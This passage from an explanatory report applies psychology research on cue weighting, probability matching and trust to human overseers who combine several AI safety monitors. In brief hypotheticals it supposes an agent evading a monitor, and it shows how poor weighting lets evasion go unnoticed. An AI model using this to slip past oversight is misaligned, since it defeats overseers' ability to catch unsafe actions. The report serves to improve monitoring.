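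In the last 50 trials, the students' median G was 0.97, but their median consistency was only 0.80 and their median achievement was 0.76. Someone who had looked only at carat weight and ignored the other three ratings would have achieved 0.84. The students lost more through inconsistency than they gained from having much better weights.

John and Edwards then asked the students how important each rating was. Six of the nine gave answers that matched how they had been estimating. The other three named cut as the most important rating, although their estimates had followed the true weights closely. Two experiments in Holzworth's bibliography support the same view. Gray (1979) found that people were better at finding a good way to predict than at sticking to it, and that the weights implied by their predictions were more accurate than the ones they stated. Sniezek (1980) found that people remembered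 past events well enough but did not apply that knowledge correctly and consistently to new predictions.

### How wrong weights can produce a high G

The argument that people know the weights relies on high values of G, but G can be high even when the weights are badly wrong. Suppose the best weights for three monitors' scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scores are equally spread. The table shows G for three overseers who use other weights, first when the monitors' scores are uncorrelated and then when each pair of monitors' scores correlates at 0.6.

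| Overseer's weights | G, uncorrelated scores | G, scores correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Best monitor only | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Reversed (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The third overseer mistakes the worst monitor for the best and the best for the worst. When the monitors are correlated, this overseer still has a G of 0.95, the same as the overseer in the worked example, who seemed to need only more consistency.

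This happens because G is an average over all the tasks. Correlated monitors agree most of the time, and when they agree, any sensible weights lead to nearly the same judgement. John and Edwards found the same effect in a second experiment, in which the ratings for colour and clarity correlated at 0.86. For the four students who saw these diamonds, eight ways of estimating their weights gave median G values between 0.94 and 1.00. Even the regression on the true prices gave clarity a negative weight, although clarity had raised the price.

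A high G means that the wrong weights reduce accuracy only slightly on average. But the tasks on which the monitors disagree may matter most to an overseer, for example when an agent has evaded one of them. If the best monitor gives a score of 90 and the other two give 20, the best weights produce a total of 55 and the reversed weights produce 34. An overseer who investigates anything above 50 would miss this task with the reversed weights, and a few such tasks among hundreds would barely change G.

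The psychologist John Castellan criticised the interpretation of G on mathematical grounds in 1973 and again in 1992. Karelaia and Hogarth found little sign of the problem in their data, partly because so many of the studies used uncorrelated cues. That offers some reassurance about the laboratory averages, but it would not apply to several monitors that read the same transcript. A G of 0.88 with two or three cues is also less impressive than it looks, because weighting two uncorrelated cues equally gives a G of 0.95 even when one deserves twice the weight of the other.

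### Taking the arithmetic out of people's hands

If people know the right weights but apply them inconsistently, they should do very well once something else applies the weights for them. Dane Peterson tested this in a 1981 dissertation, which Holzworth summarises. Participants assigned a numerical weight to each cue, and Peterson's procedure calculated the estimate from those weights, so inconsistency in combining the cues could not affect the result. Participants then compared the estimate with the true value.

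Most of them did not improve their weights and tried different ones more or less at random. The few who did improve appeared to work systematically, moving the weights in small steps from one extreme to the other. Peterson concluded that most people were unable to learn how important the cues were.

Peterson and Pitz (1985), in *Explicit cue weighting in a prediction task*, ran two further experiments with only two cues. In the first, half of the participants stated weights in this way and the other half estimated the outcome directly. Most participants again seemed to test ideas about the weights at random. The second experiment showed that people tried suitable weights at some point but did not keep them for enough trials to find out how good they were.

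An example with two monitors shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the best weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and both monitors' scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 20. Actual harm differs from the weighted sum by a random error with a standard deviation of 10. This makes Re 0.84, a little better than the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's data. If the scores are uncorrelated and both the scores and the error follow bell curves, equal weights come closer to the actual harm than the best weights on 41% of tasks. Someone who drops the best weights after one bad miss is therefore acting on almost no evidence. Equal weights still have the smaller total squared error about one time in five over ten tasks, and about one time in 40 over 50 tasks.

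Despite these results, people who make ordinary judgements can learn something about the weights. John and Edwards' students estimated prices directly and reached a median G of 0.97 with uncorrelated cues, which requires fairly accurate weights. Choosing numbers for the weights may be a harder way to learn than making estimates and correcting them, and Gray's finding that people predict better than they can explain also suggests this. But Peterson's results show that inconsistency doesn't fully explain poor performance. A tool that let overseers set the weights of their monitors and then did the arithmetic would make their judgements consistent, but many overseers might never find the right weights.

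## Matching a cue's validity versus weighting it optimally

Psychologists use "matching" for three things. The matching index, G, compares the weights a person uses with the best weights. Validity matching means making judgements that correlate with each cue only as strongly as the outcome does. Probability matching means choosing each answer as often as it is right, for example by treating 70% of a monitor's flags as real because 70% of them are. An overseer can have a perfect G and still lose a good deal of accuracy through validity matching, so people who are said to have "matched" the cues may have performed excellently or only moderately well.

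### The right proportions with too much noise

Suppose two monitors' scores are uncorrelated with each other and correlate with actual harm at 0.6 and 0.4. Together they give a predictability of √(0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.72. The table compares an overseer who matches these validities with an ideal overseer.

| | Validity matching | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of ratings with the better monitor | 0.60 | 0.83 |
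| Correlation of ratings with the worse monitor | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Matching index (G) | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.72 | 1 |
| Achievement | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Both overseers weight the monitors in the correct ratio of 3 to 2, but they differ in consistency. Harm depends partly on things the monitors don't detect, which is why it correlates with their scores at only 0.6 and 0.4. The validity matcher's ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to either the scores or the harm. In the lens model equation, this lowers the matcher's consistency (Rs) to the level of the harm's predictability (Re), so achievement is Re² instead of Re. In the 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, where predictability was 0.83, validity matching would have given an achievement of 0.69.

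### Treating 70% of flags as real

Suppose 70% of a monitor's flags are real and the overseer has no other information about them. If the overseer picks 70% of the flags at random and treats those as real, the share of correct decisions is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Treating every flag as real would be right 70% of the time. Psychologists call this maximizing, because it gives the most correct answers.

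Probability matching is validity matching for yes-or-no judgements. If half of all tasks are unsafe and a monitor flags 70% of the unsafe ones and 30% of the safe ones, its validity is 0.40. An overseer who calls 70% of flagged tasks and 30% of unflagged tasks unsafe makes judgements that correlate with the monitor at 0.40, the same as the truth does. Those judgements correlate with the truth at only 0.16, the square of 0.40.

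When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the overseer should no longer try to maximize the number of correct answers, but choosing at random is still a poor policy. With the figures given earlier, investigating all 114 of the reasoning monitor's flags saves a net 526 hours. An overseer who investigated a random 14% of them, because 14% are correct, would check 16 flags, find about two unsafe tasks and save about 74 hours.

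### How close people came

Holzworth summarises three early laboratory experiments, all unrelated to AI, which suggest that people learn to use cues roughly in proportion to their validity. In the earliest, from 1962, S. A. Summers showed ninth-grade students three visual cues that differed in validity. The students used the cues more successfully as the session went on, and the correlation between each cue and their answers was proportional to the cue's validity throughout.

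That result is good news about the students' weights, but it does not show whether they were matching validities or doing something better. In the two-monitor example, the validity matcher's correlations (0.60 and 0.40) are in the same proportion as the ideal overseer's (0.83 and 0.55) and differ only in size.

Participants in the 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers did better than they would have by validity matching, even though their weights were more equal than the optimal ones. Their achievement was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for validity matching, and their consistency was about 0.90, compared with 0.83.

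Those weights are averages, and they make the individual participants look better than they were. If the cues were uncorrelated and equally spread, a person who used the average weights would have a G of 0.99, whereas the participants' G was about 0.94. Some people presumably gave a cue too much weight and others gave it too little, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. A company that averaged the weights of all its overseers could likewise overestimate how well individual overseers had learned.

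Azuma and Cronbach (1966) had a more basic objection to describing people by such correlations. Their participants estimated a number from several cues and then saw the correct value. The participants divided the cases into groups and worked out a separate rule for each. An overseer might likewise trust a probe on short tasks and ignore it on long ones, and a single weight would not describe either habit.

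Dudycha and Naylor (1966) reported the result closest to pure validity matching. They assigned ten people to each of six groups, who made predictions from two uncorrelated cues. The first cue had a validity of 0.80 or 0.40, and the second had a validity of 0.20, 0.40 or 0.60. People's weights were close to optimal, and their consistency was close to the predictability of the outcome. This is the pattern in the validity-matching column of the table above.

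### When a second cue does harm

Dudycha and Naylor also reported that adding a second cue always helped when the first had low validity and always hurt when the first had high validity. If the same were true of monitors, overseers who already had one very good monitor could become less accurate when given another.

Validity matching does not predict this. The next table shows the achievement it would produce for each of their pairs and for the first cue alone.

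| First cue | Second cue | Achievement with validity matching | Best possible achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | None | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Adding a cue should always have improved predictions, whether people matched validities or responded perfectly. The hardest case to explain is the pair with validities of 0.80 and 0.60. Two uncorrelated cues with those validities determine the outcome completely, so a group that came close to matching should have made almost perfect predictions. Either that group fell well short of matching, or Dudycha and Naylor compared it with a higher standard than matching on the strong cue alone. Holzworth lists six groups with two cues and none with one,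 so the harm from adding a cue depends on which single-cue performance Dudycha and Naylor used for comparison.

*The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance* (Rose, 1974) calls the harm a "distraction effect" in a list of findings it credits to a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein. The label doesn't explain how a weak cue distracts people from a strong one.

Small errors would be enough to cancel the benefit of adding the weakest cue. Matching predicts a gain of only 0.04 when a cue with a validity of 0.20 joins one with a validity of 0.80. The weak cue should get a quarter of the strong cue's weight, and a person who gave it two-thirds would lose the whole gain. A person with perfect weights would also lose it if their consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.78. Goldsberry's students, who judged job applicants from skill ratings, had a slightly larger fall in consistency when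 they went from three ratings to four. A weak monitor can therefore do harm even if nobody misjudges it badly, but this argument does not hold for a second monitor with a validity of 0.60.

### Averaging where people should add

Lichtenstein, Earle and Slovic (1974), in *Cue Utilization in a Numerical Prediction Task*, also used Dudycha and Naylor's cue validities of 0.80 and 0.40. They trained 40 students on each cue separately, showing them the true value after each of 80 predictions per cue. The students kept graphs with lines showing the best prediction from each cue alone. They then made 60 predictions from both cues, without feedback. The researchers told them that the cues were independent but not how to combine them.

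They did well by the usual measures, with an average G of 0.99 and an average consistency of 0.86. With a predictability of 0.89, these values imply an achievement of about 0.76, not far below the 0.80 that validity matching would give.

Individual predictions look much worse. Both cues and the outcome averaged 50. On one trial the strong cue was 60, which by itself called for a prediction of 58, and the weak cue was 56, which by itself called for 52.4. Both cues pointed to an above-average outcome. The ideal response adds their effects:

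50 + 8 + 2.4 = 60.4

Six of the students had seen the strong cue first and generally followed the line on the graph. Their first prediction was 58. After seeing the weak cue, which also pointed upward, they lowered it to 54.8 on average. That is close to 55.2, the average of the two separate predictions. Across the experiment, averaging fitted the answers of at least 38 of the 40 students better than adding did.

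An overseer who averaged predictions in this way would become less worried when a second monitor returned a mildly suspicious score, although that score should increase the worry. The lens model measures do not reveal this error, because averaging two predictions halves the weight of both cues, and G and achievement stay the same when all the weights shrink by the same proportion. Averaging therefore can't explain the harm that Dudycha and Naylor reported. But it would matter to an overseer who acts whenever concern passes a fixed level. It would also matter to one who has a second monitor's score for only some of the tasks, because tasks with two bad scores could be ranked as less concerning than tasks with one.

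The order of the cues also affected their weights. The strong cue, whose best weight was 0.80, had an average weight of 0.49 when it came second and 0.32 when it came first. The weak cue, whose best weight was 0.40, had an average weight of 0.26 when it came second and 0.18 when it came first. If overseers respond to monitors in the same way, they will give a monitor more weight when a dashboard shows it last, even though the order doesn't affect its reliability.

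### Results that do not fit matching

Naylor and Clark (1968) tested single cues more thoroughly and found little or no matching. Nine groups of ten students each made 200 predictions from one cue, whose correlation with the outcome ranged from −0.80 to +0.80. According to Holzworth, students with positive cues overmatched, meaning that their predictions correlated with the cue more strongly than the outcome did. They overmatched more when the cue was weaker.

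A high correlation between someone's predictions and a weak cue does not by itself mean that they trust the cue too much. With only one cue available, the ideal predictions correlate with it perfectly, however weak it is. Suppose a cue's validity, its correlation with the outcome, is 0.20. The ideal predictions would then also correlate with the outcome at 0.20. Predictions that correlate with the cue at 0.50 would correlate with the outcome at 0.10, while predictions that match the cue's validity, correlating with it at 0.20, would reach only 0.04.

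In a later experiment, Brehmer and Lindberg (1970) gave 54 students single cues with validities of 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. Relative consistency was the same at all three levels, but the students made more extreme predictions when the cue was weaker. This would explain the overmatching, which is a mistake. If a monitor's validity is 0.20, a score one standard deviation above average should raise the expected harm by only a fifth of a standard deviation. An overseer who reacts more strongly may rank the tasks correctly and still investigate far too many of them.

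Naylor and Clark's students gave too little weight to negative cues, which fall as the outcome rises. Naylor and Clark thought this was because people generally expect related things to rise together. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, many people likewise failed to learn that an AI's high confidence went with wrong answers. Overseers may therefore learn more slowly from a monitor whose low scores indicate danger, and a developer can avoid the problem by reversing the scale.

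In Björkman (1969), 50 students predicted which of two outcomes would follow one of two cues. On average, they relied on the cue more than matching would predict when its validity was high and less when its validity was low. The response format may partly explain the difference from Naylor and Clark. People choosing between two answers can only vary how often they give each one, while people estimating a quantity can also make their estimates too extreme.

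When several cues appear together, people may rely on the best one more than simple weighting would suggest. Himmelfarb (1970) ran two experiments in which 69 students learned how well single facial features predicted a person's category, and then classified people with several of those features. The best-fitting model was a weighted average in which each cue's weight depended on how often it had led to a correct answer, but the students relied on the most valid cue even more than this model predicted. Ideal weights also favor the better cue more than success rates do. If two cues are right 90% and 60% of the time, and the two answers are equally likely, the better cue should get more than five times the weight of the other, although its success rate is only one and a half times as high.

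Himmelfarb also found no sign that people added cues together when the cues agreed. This supports the averaging result that Lichtenstein and colleagues found in a quite different task.

How often a cue appears can distort people's estimates of its validity. Bauer (1972) had 144 students predict events from two cues. The students tended to underestimate the validity of the rarer cue and overestimate that of the more common one, and when betting they generally chose the more common cue, whatever its validity. In the earlier example, monitor A flags about 1% of tasks and monitor C about 30%. A's flags are far stronger evidence, but overseers who behaved like Bauer's students would underrate A and overrate C.

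### Error, search for a pattern or early stage

Psychologists disagree about why people match probabilities when maximizing would give more correct answers. One explanation is that people are looking for a pattern. Peterson and Ulehla (1965) tested this by having 21 people throw a die to produce the events they were predicting, which made a pattern implausible. Another 21 predicted events from prearranged sequences. The people who threw the die maximized more often.

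Overseers have a better reason to look for patterns than people who predict dice rolls. A monitor's false alarms may come mostly from one kind of task, and an overseer who notices this can do better than someone who treats every flag as real. If there is no such pattern, acting on an imagined one could reduce accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points in the 70% example.

Other psychologists regard matching as a simple error. They think people easily come up with splitting their answers 70 to 30 because that split resembles the expected outcomes, and that many never consider giving the more likely answer every time. If these psychologists are right, briefly explaining maximizing should help at least some overseers.

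Matching may also be an early stage of learning. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), among others, found that people moved beyond matching toward maximizing when they earned money for correct answers or had long training. In those tasks, people knew only how often each outcome had occurred. White and Koehler (2007) cite these results in *Choice Strategies in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* but question whether practice changes people's strategy when there are several cues.

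In White and Koehler's experiments, 60 and 91 students used four symptoms to predict which of two strains of flu a patient had. The students first observed 100 patients and then responded to 300 more, learning the correct answer each time. Sometimes they chose a strain, and sometimes they estimated how likely it was, so White and Koehler could compare the students' choices with what the students believed instead of with the true probabilities. Most students chose the strain they considered more likely, and practice did not change how they chose.

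Someone who always picks the option they think is more likely can look like a probability matcher if their beliefs are unsteady. Suppose such a person sees the same symptoms four times and estimates the chance of one strain at 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. They will pick that strain three times out of four, and an observer who saw only the choices might conclude that they were matching a probability of 75%. According to White and Koehler, earlier evidence that people switch to maximizing with practice may instead reflect beliefs that become steadier and more extreme.

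Matching can also be misleading when it appears only in the totals. In a 1968 experiment by S. A. Summers, fifty people could predict outcomes from a cue or from how common each outcome was overall. Their responses to the individual cues went beyond matching, and their number of correct answers approached the number possible with maximizing. Yet they predicted each outcome about as often as it occurred, which looks like probability matching. Likewise, an overseer who stops 2% of tasks when 2% are unsafe may be using the monitors well or picking tasks at random, and the total does not show which.

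These explanations call for different remedies. An overseer who deliberately treats some flags as false to keep the proportions right can stop. One whose estimate of a monitor changes from task to task may need to see the monitor's measured hit and false-alarm rates on the screen. Even a steady estimate can be wrong. White and Koehler cite earlier experiments in which people gave too much weight to cues compared with the base rate, and to the presence of some cues compared with the absence of others. Overseers with the same habits would overestimate the danger when only monitor A raises a flag.

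## Treating unequal monitors as if they were equal

An overseer can avoid learning weights by giving every monitor the same weight. This involves counting how many monitors flagged a task or, if the monitors give scores, putting the scores on a common scale and adding them. An overseer can do this without believing that the monitors are equally good. People sometimes weight their sources equally even after learning how much they differ, and in some circumstances they lose very little by it.

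System-wide trust differs from equal weighting but leads to similar mistakes. An overseer with system-wide trust loses trust in every monitor when one fails, while an overseer with component-specific trust judges each monitor on its own record. Suppose an overseer's trust is 90 out of 100 in monitor A and 60 in monitor C, and C then raises a run of false alarms. Trust in C might fall to 40. Trust in A would stay at 90 if it were component-specific, but might fall to 75 if it were system-wide. The overseer would still give A more weight than C, but A's next flag would get less attention than it deserves. Equal weighting can occur before any monitor has failed, because an overseer can count each monitor's flag as one vote from the first day.

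### Rows of gauges

Psychologists have tested equal weighting most directly with displays that resemble an instrument panel. For the 1989 dissertation *Detection of visual signals consisting of multiple information sources*, Elvers showed people a row of analog gauges and asked whether the readings came from a signal or from background noise. Elvers made some gauges more diagnostic (gave them a higher d') by moving their average readings for signals and for noise further apart.

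The rows contained 3, 6, 9 or 15 gauges. Elvers expected people to weight each gauge in proportion to how diagnostic it was, as an ideal observer would. They favoured the more diagnostic gauges only when there were three, and even then much less than they should have. With six or more, they weighted every gauge equally.

Elvers worked out people's weights from their decisions, without having to ask them. The analysis used a method that Bruce Berg had developed for sequences of sounds, according to *Auditory Pattern Memory*, a 1989 report by Elvers's adviser, Sorkin. Sorkin concluded that observers find it very difficult to use the best weights when some parts of a display are more diagnostic than others.

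The result fits the lens model studies, in which people's weights were further from the best ones when they had more than three cues. But reading gauges differs from oversight in ways that could matter. How diagnostic a gauge was depended on its position in the row, so people had to remember which positions were good and apply this to all the readings at once. An overseer usually has longer to think and can identify monitors by name. Still, a company that runs a classifier, a model-written review and a handful of probes already has more than three monitors.

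A 1996 experiment from Sorkin's laboratory tested whether the display could help people weight its elements. It used nine elements and varied their reliability by making some readings noisier than others. If two gauges have the same difference between their average readings with and without a signal, but one has half the standard deviation, its d' is twice as high and its raw reading should get four times the weight. People gave the reliable elements only slightly more weight than the unreliable ones. They weighted best, and detected the most, when the brightness of each element showed how reliable it was. In a follow-up, the marking showed people where the reliable sources were, but their weights still did not reach the ideal.

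If the same holds for monitors, a dashboard should show each monitor's reliability next to its signal, although the overseer would probably still underweight the best monitor.

The same kind of display has also produced much better results. *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Fischler and Sorkin, 2006) describes experiments in which each member of a team saw a separate set of gauges, and the team then had to agree on whether a signal was present. The teams combined their members' estimates with high efficiency relative to the ideal rule, and every team did better than its best member. Members spoke in turn and could revise their estimates after hearing the others, so they had more opportunity to combine the evidence than one person facing fifteen gauges alone. That may explain part of the difference, and it suggests that an overseer might do better by going through the monitors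 one at a time than by looking at them all at once.

Fischler and Sorkin also found that participants relied heavily on majority votes when combining their own estimate with those of two advisers. The advisers were nearly as good as the participants, so this hurt performance only when an adviser's estimates were not independent of the participant's own.

### When one faulty aid affects trust in another

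Research on automation has concentrated on how people treat a good aid when they use it alongside a bad one. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges while steering a cursor in a task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. People appeared to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate of the system's reliability rather than evaluate each aid separately.

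In its extreme form, system-wide trust gives monitors equal weights, which would be a serious mistake for monitors A and C. Their hit rates average 75%, and their false-alarm rates average 15.5%. An overseer who attributed those averages to both monitors would think that a flag from either one multiplied the odds of an unsafe task by about 5, instead of by 90 for A and 2 for C.

The participants may have been too busy to judge each aid separately. A follow-up experiment therefore dropped the second task, added more aids, and varied how much information and feedback people received. The information and feedback improved performance overall, but in nearly every condition people's reliance on the aids still followed the system-wide pattern.

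Earlier work had suggested the opposite. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews two studies from the 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people lost trust in it but not in the other two.

Later researchers mostly found that one unreliable component lowered people's trust in the others, even when the researchers tried to prevent it. In 2016, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave people feedback on each component's performance. People learned to tell the components apart, but the unreliable one still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. Kluck and colleagues (2018) gave half of their participants four drones that looked alike and the other half four that differed in colour, wing shape and size.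 One drone in each set was unreliable, and it reduced trust in the others in both groups.

Lopez and colleagues tried to separate the components more strongly by giving each one its own voice. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students had a single assistant for all the rooms, while the other half had a separate assistant for each room, with a different name and voice. The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it worked only 60% of the time in the living room but still worked perfectly in the other three rooms. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

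| | Before the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, the failures affected trust only in the living room. With one voice, they also changed trust in the other rooms, so Lopez and colleagues describe the one-voice group as having system-wide trust. But trust in those rooms went up, the opposite of what happened in the drone experiments. It also became more accurate, because the other rooms never failed. Lopez and colleagues consider whether these students were simply learning how good the reliable rooms were, but that doesn't explain why the students with four voices did not learn it too.

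The voices made less difference to what people did. Students in both groups used the automation less in the living room after it started failing, and the number of voices did not significantly affect this. Giving each monitor its own name and voice might change what overseers say about the monitors without changing how they respond to them.

The most recent experiment again supports system-wide trust. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), people watched two drones fly to their destinations while also managing an automated aid for avoiding collisions. When one drone was unreliable, people trusted and used a perfectly reliable one less. The drop in use is more worrying for an overseer, because it would mean investigating fewer of a good monitor's flags after a different monitor had been wrong.

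### Fighter pilots who kept the drones apart

Nearly all of these participants were students who had used the system for an hour or less. Lyons, Mator and colleagues ran a similar test with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator (*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*). The "pull-down effect" is the loss of trust in good components because of a bad one. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones, watched the drones for errors, and chose one to strike a ground target (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). Four of the scenarios included an unreliable drone.

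The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no significant difference, so the pilots apparently did not need such help to distinguish between them. The pilots reported a higher workload when dealing with the unreliable drone.

The experiment had only 13 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication with other people and in other fields. The result is still evidence against the idea that trust inevitably spreads. The pilots were also busy, which makes it harder to attribute system-wide trust to a heavy workload alone.

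Expertise may have made the difference. Time with the system may have too, because Lee and Moray's participants came back over several days. Lopez and colleagues could find only three studies of that length, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. The pilots' task may also have mattered, because they had to choose one drone over the rest and so had a reason to compare individual drones. If experience made the difference, overseers who work with the same monitors for months may do better than the students did. None of these studies tested that with monitors of an AI system, and in all of them people could find out fairly easily which component had failed.

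Overseers can also reasonably let their trust in one monitor affect their trust in another. If two monitors run on the same language model and one misses an obvious password theft, that miss is evidence about the other's reliability. In an example from Lopez and colleagues, a processing plant is safe only when every subsystem works, so an operator should stop relying on all of them once one becomes unreliable. Letting trust spread this way is an error when the monitors fail for unrelated reasons.

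### Giving a weaker partner an equal say

People also weight other people's opinions too equally. In an experiment run in Denmark, Iran and China, pairs of participants made visual judgements together. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to the partner's opinion and compared it with the best possible weight. The weights were nearly equal whatever the real difference in ability, so the better partner relied too much on the other's opinion and the worse partner relied too little. This happened even when participants received explicit feedback on the difference in their abilities, and when they could earn money by being accurate as a pair.

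*Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group judgement, calls this an equality bias and suggests that treating everyone as equal may help to avoid conflict or spread responsibility for a difficult decision. An overseer has no need to avoid conflict with a classifier, but may still want to spread responsibility, because after an incident it could be easier to defend having followed two monitors out of three than having overruled them.

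The review also mentions that members of small groups tend to match each other's confidence, which hides differences in ability. Model-written reviews could similarly hide differences between monitors if a good monitor and a poor one write in the same assured tone.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* discusses an experiment in which Bahrami and colleagues asked pairs of people to compare the contrast of faint images. Each person first decided privately, then the two discussed the cases on which they disagreed. Pairs with similar sensitivity did better together than their better member did alone. When one partner was much less sensitive, the pair did no better than the more sensitive one.

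The results fitted a model in which people share only a ratio: how strong their impression was, divided by how noisy their impressions usually are. That is roughly what someone conveys by saying "I'm fairly sure". The partner can't recover the two numbers from the ratio, so a strong impression from a poor observer sounds the same as a weaker impression from a good one. If the pair simply adds the two ratios, its sensitivity is

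combined d' = (d'₁ + d'₂)/√2

Equal weighting gives the same result, because rescaling each monitor's score to a standard deviation of 1 turns it into a ratio of the same kind. Two partners who each have a d' of 1 would reach 1.41 together. Partners with 1 and 0.3 would reach 0.92, which is less than the better one would reach alone. The pair gains from cooperating only if the weaker member's d' is more than about 41% of the stronger member's.

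### Dawes's argument for equal weights

Given all this, it may seem odd that equal weighting has a strong reputation among psychologists who study prediction. Much of that reputation comes from a 1979 article by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that adding up the cues with equal weights usually predicts nearly as well as the best possible weights, and sometimes better than weights that someone has estimated from data. The argument depends on five premises:

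1. Someone has chosen cues that are related to the outcome and knows in which direction each one points.
2. The cues are on a common scale.
3. The cues are not negatively correlated with one another.
4. Under these conditions, weighted sums with quite different positive weights put cases in much the same order, so weights that are somewhat wrong cost little.
5. Nobody is given the best weights. People have to estimate them from past cases, and estimates from a short record contain a lot of error, which equal weights avoid.

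For the fourth premise, Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated cues, X and Y. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y give the larger weight to different cues, but they still correlate at 0.80. Accuracy hardly changes near the best weights, which Dawes describes with a borrowed term, "flat maximum." This is also why wrong weights can produce a high G.

For the fifth, Dawes gives a rule of thumb, based on simulations, that estimated weights need a record of 15 to 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights do. The next table shows three data sets Dawes used to support the argument. The numbers are correlations between the prediction and the outcome. "Estimated weights" are fitted to one set of cases and used to predict another, and "best weights" are fitted to the whole set in hindsight.

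| Outcome | Cases | Cues | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Equal weights beat the estimated ones for both groups of students. This held for the faculty ratings even though the estimates came from half the sample, or about 18 students per cue, which is already within Dawes's range. For the psychiatric patients, with 78 patients per cue, equal weights did clearly worse, reaching about three quarters of the possible correlation. So Dawes's own data include a case where a long record made the weights worth estimating.

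Dawes also compared equal weights with 10,000 sets of random positive weights for each set of data. Equal weights did better than the random sets did on average, and Dawes proved that this always holds when every cue is positively related to the outcome. An overseer who has no idea which monitor is best should therefore weight them equally instead of guessing.

### Whether the premises hold for monitors

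The first premise is fairly safe when a company has tested its monitors, but it can fail without warning. If an agent learns to evade a monitor completely, that monitor's d' drops to 0. An overseer who weights the monitors equally still counts its score, which is now pure noise and dilutes the information from the others.

Dawes's equal weights apply only to scores that have been divided by their standard deviations. Suppose a probe returns scores from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a model-written review gives ratings from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Adding the raw numbers would give the review 20 times the influence of the probe.

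When applied to flags, the same step gives more weight to monitors that flag rarely. Monitor A flags about 1% of tasks, B about 10% and C about 30%. Rare flags have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives A nearly three times the weight of B and more than four times the weight of C. The weighted total ranks all eight combinations of flags in the correct order of suspicion, which counting votes does not. This works here because the best monitor happens to flag least, but a monitor that flagged 1% of tasks at random would get as much weight as A.

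Dawes's fifth premise applies even more strongly to overseers than to the people who predicted students' grades. With three monitors, 15 to 20 cases per monitor is 45 to 60 tasks. If 2% of tasks are unsafe, only about one of those would be, which is too few to learn much about hit rates. Dawes also recommends equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome, such as a student's professional success 20 years later. Overseers who never find out whether a task was unsafe are in that position.

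That leaves the flat maximum, which is really a claim about how much the monitors differ.

### The cost with independent monitors

For independent monitors whose scores have the same spread, equal weights give

combined d' = (d'₁ + d'₂ + … + d'ₙ)/√n

while the best weights give the square root of the sum of the squares, as before. The table applies both formulas to four sets of monitors.

| d' of the monitors | Best monitor alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
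|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9 and 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| 2, 1 and 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.29 |
| 3.6, 1.8 and 0.8 (A, B and C) | 3.61 | 3.57 | 4.11 |
| One at 2 and eight at 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 2.17 |

In the first row, Dawes is clearly right. Equal weights capture almost everything the monitors offer, and an overseer would gain nothing noticeable from learning that one monitor is slightly better than another.

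In the second row, equal weights reach 88% of the best possible d' but barely improve on the best monitor alone, so the overseer gains almost nothing from reading the other two. The result is similar for monitors A, B and C, where the overseer would do slightly better using A alone than weighting all three equally.

The last row shows what happens when a company adds eight weak monitors to one good one. If the overseer can accept a false-alarm rate of 1% and the scores follow bell curves, the good monitor alone would catch 37% of unsafe tasks. Adding the weak ones with the best weights would raise that to 44%, while weighting all nine equally would cut it to about 20%. Elvers's observers, who weighted equally whenever they had six or more gauges, would catch only a little more than half as many unsafe tasks as their best source could have caught alone.

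The overseer can avoid much of this loss without knowing the exact weights, for example by leaving out weak monitors. When an overseer weights independent monitors equally, adding another helps only if its d' is more than about half the average d' of the existing monitors. The exact threshold is 41% of the average when adding a second monitor, as for a pair of observers, and approaches 50% as the number of monitors grows. In the second row, the monitor with a d' of 0.5 falls below this threshold, and dropping it raises the result of equal weighting from 2.02 to 2.12.

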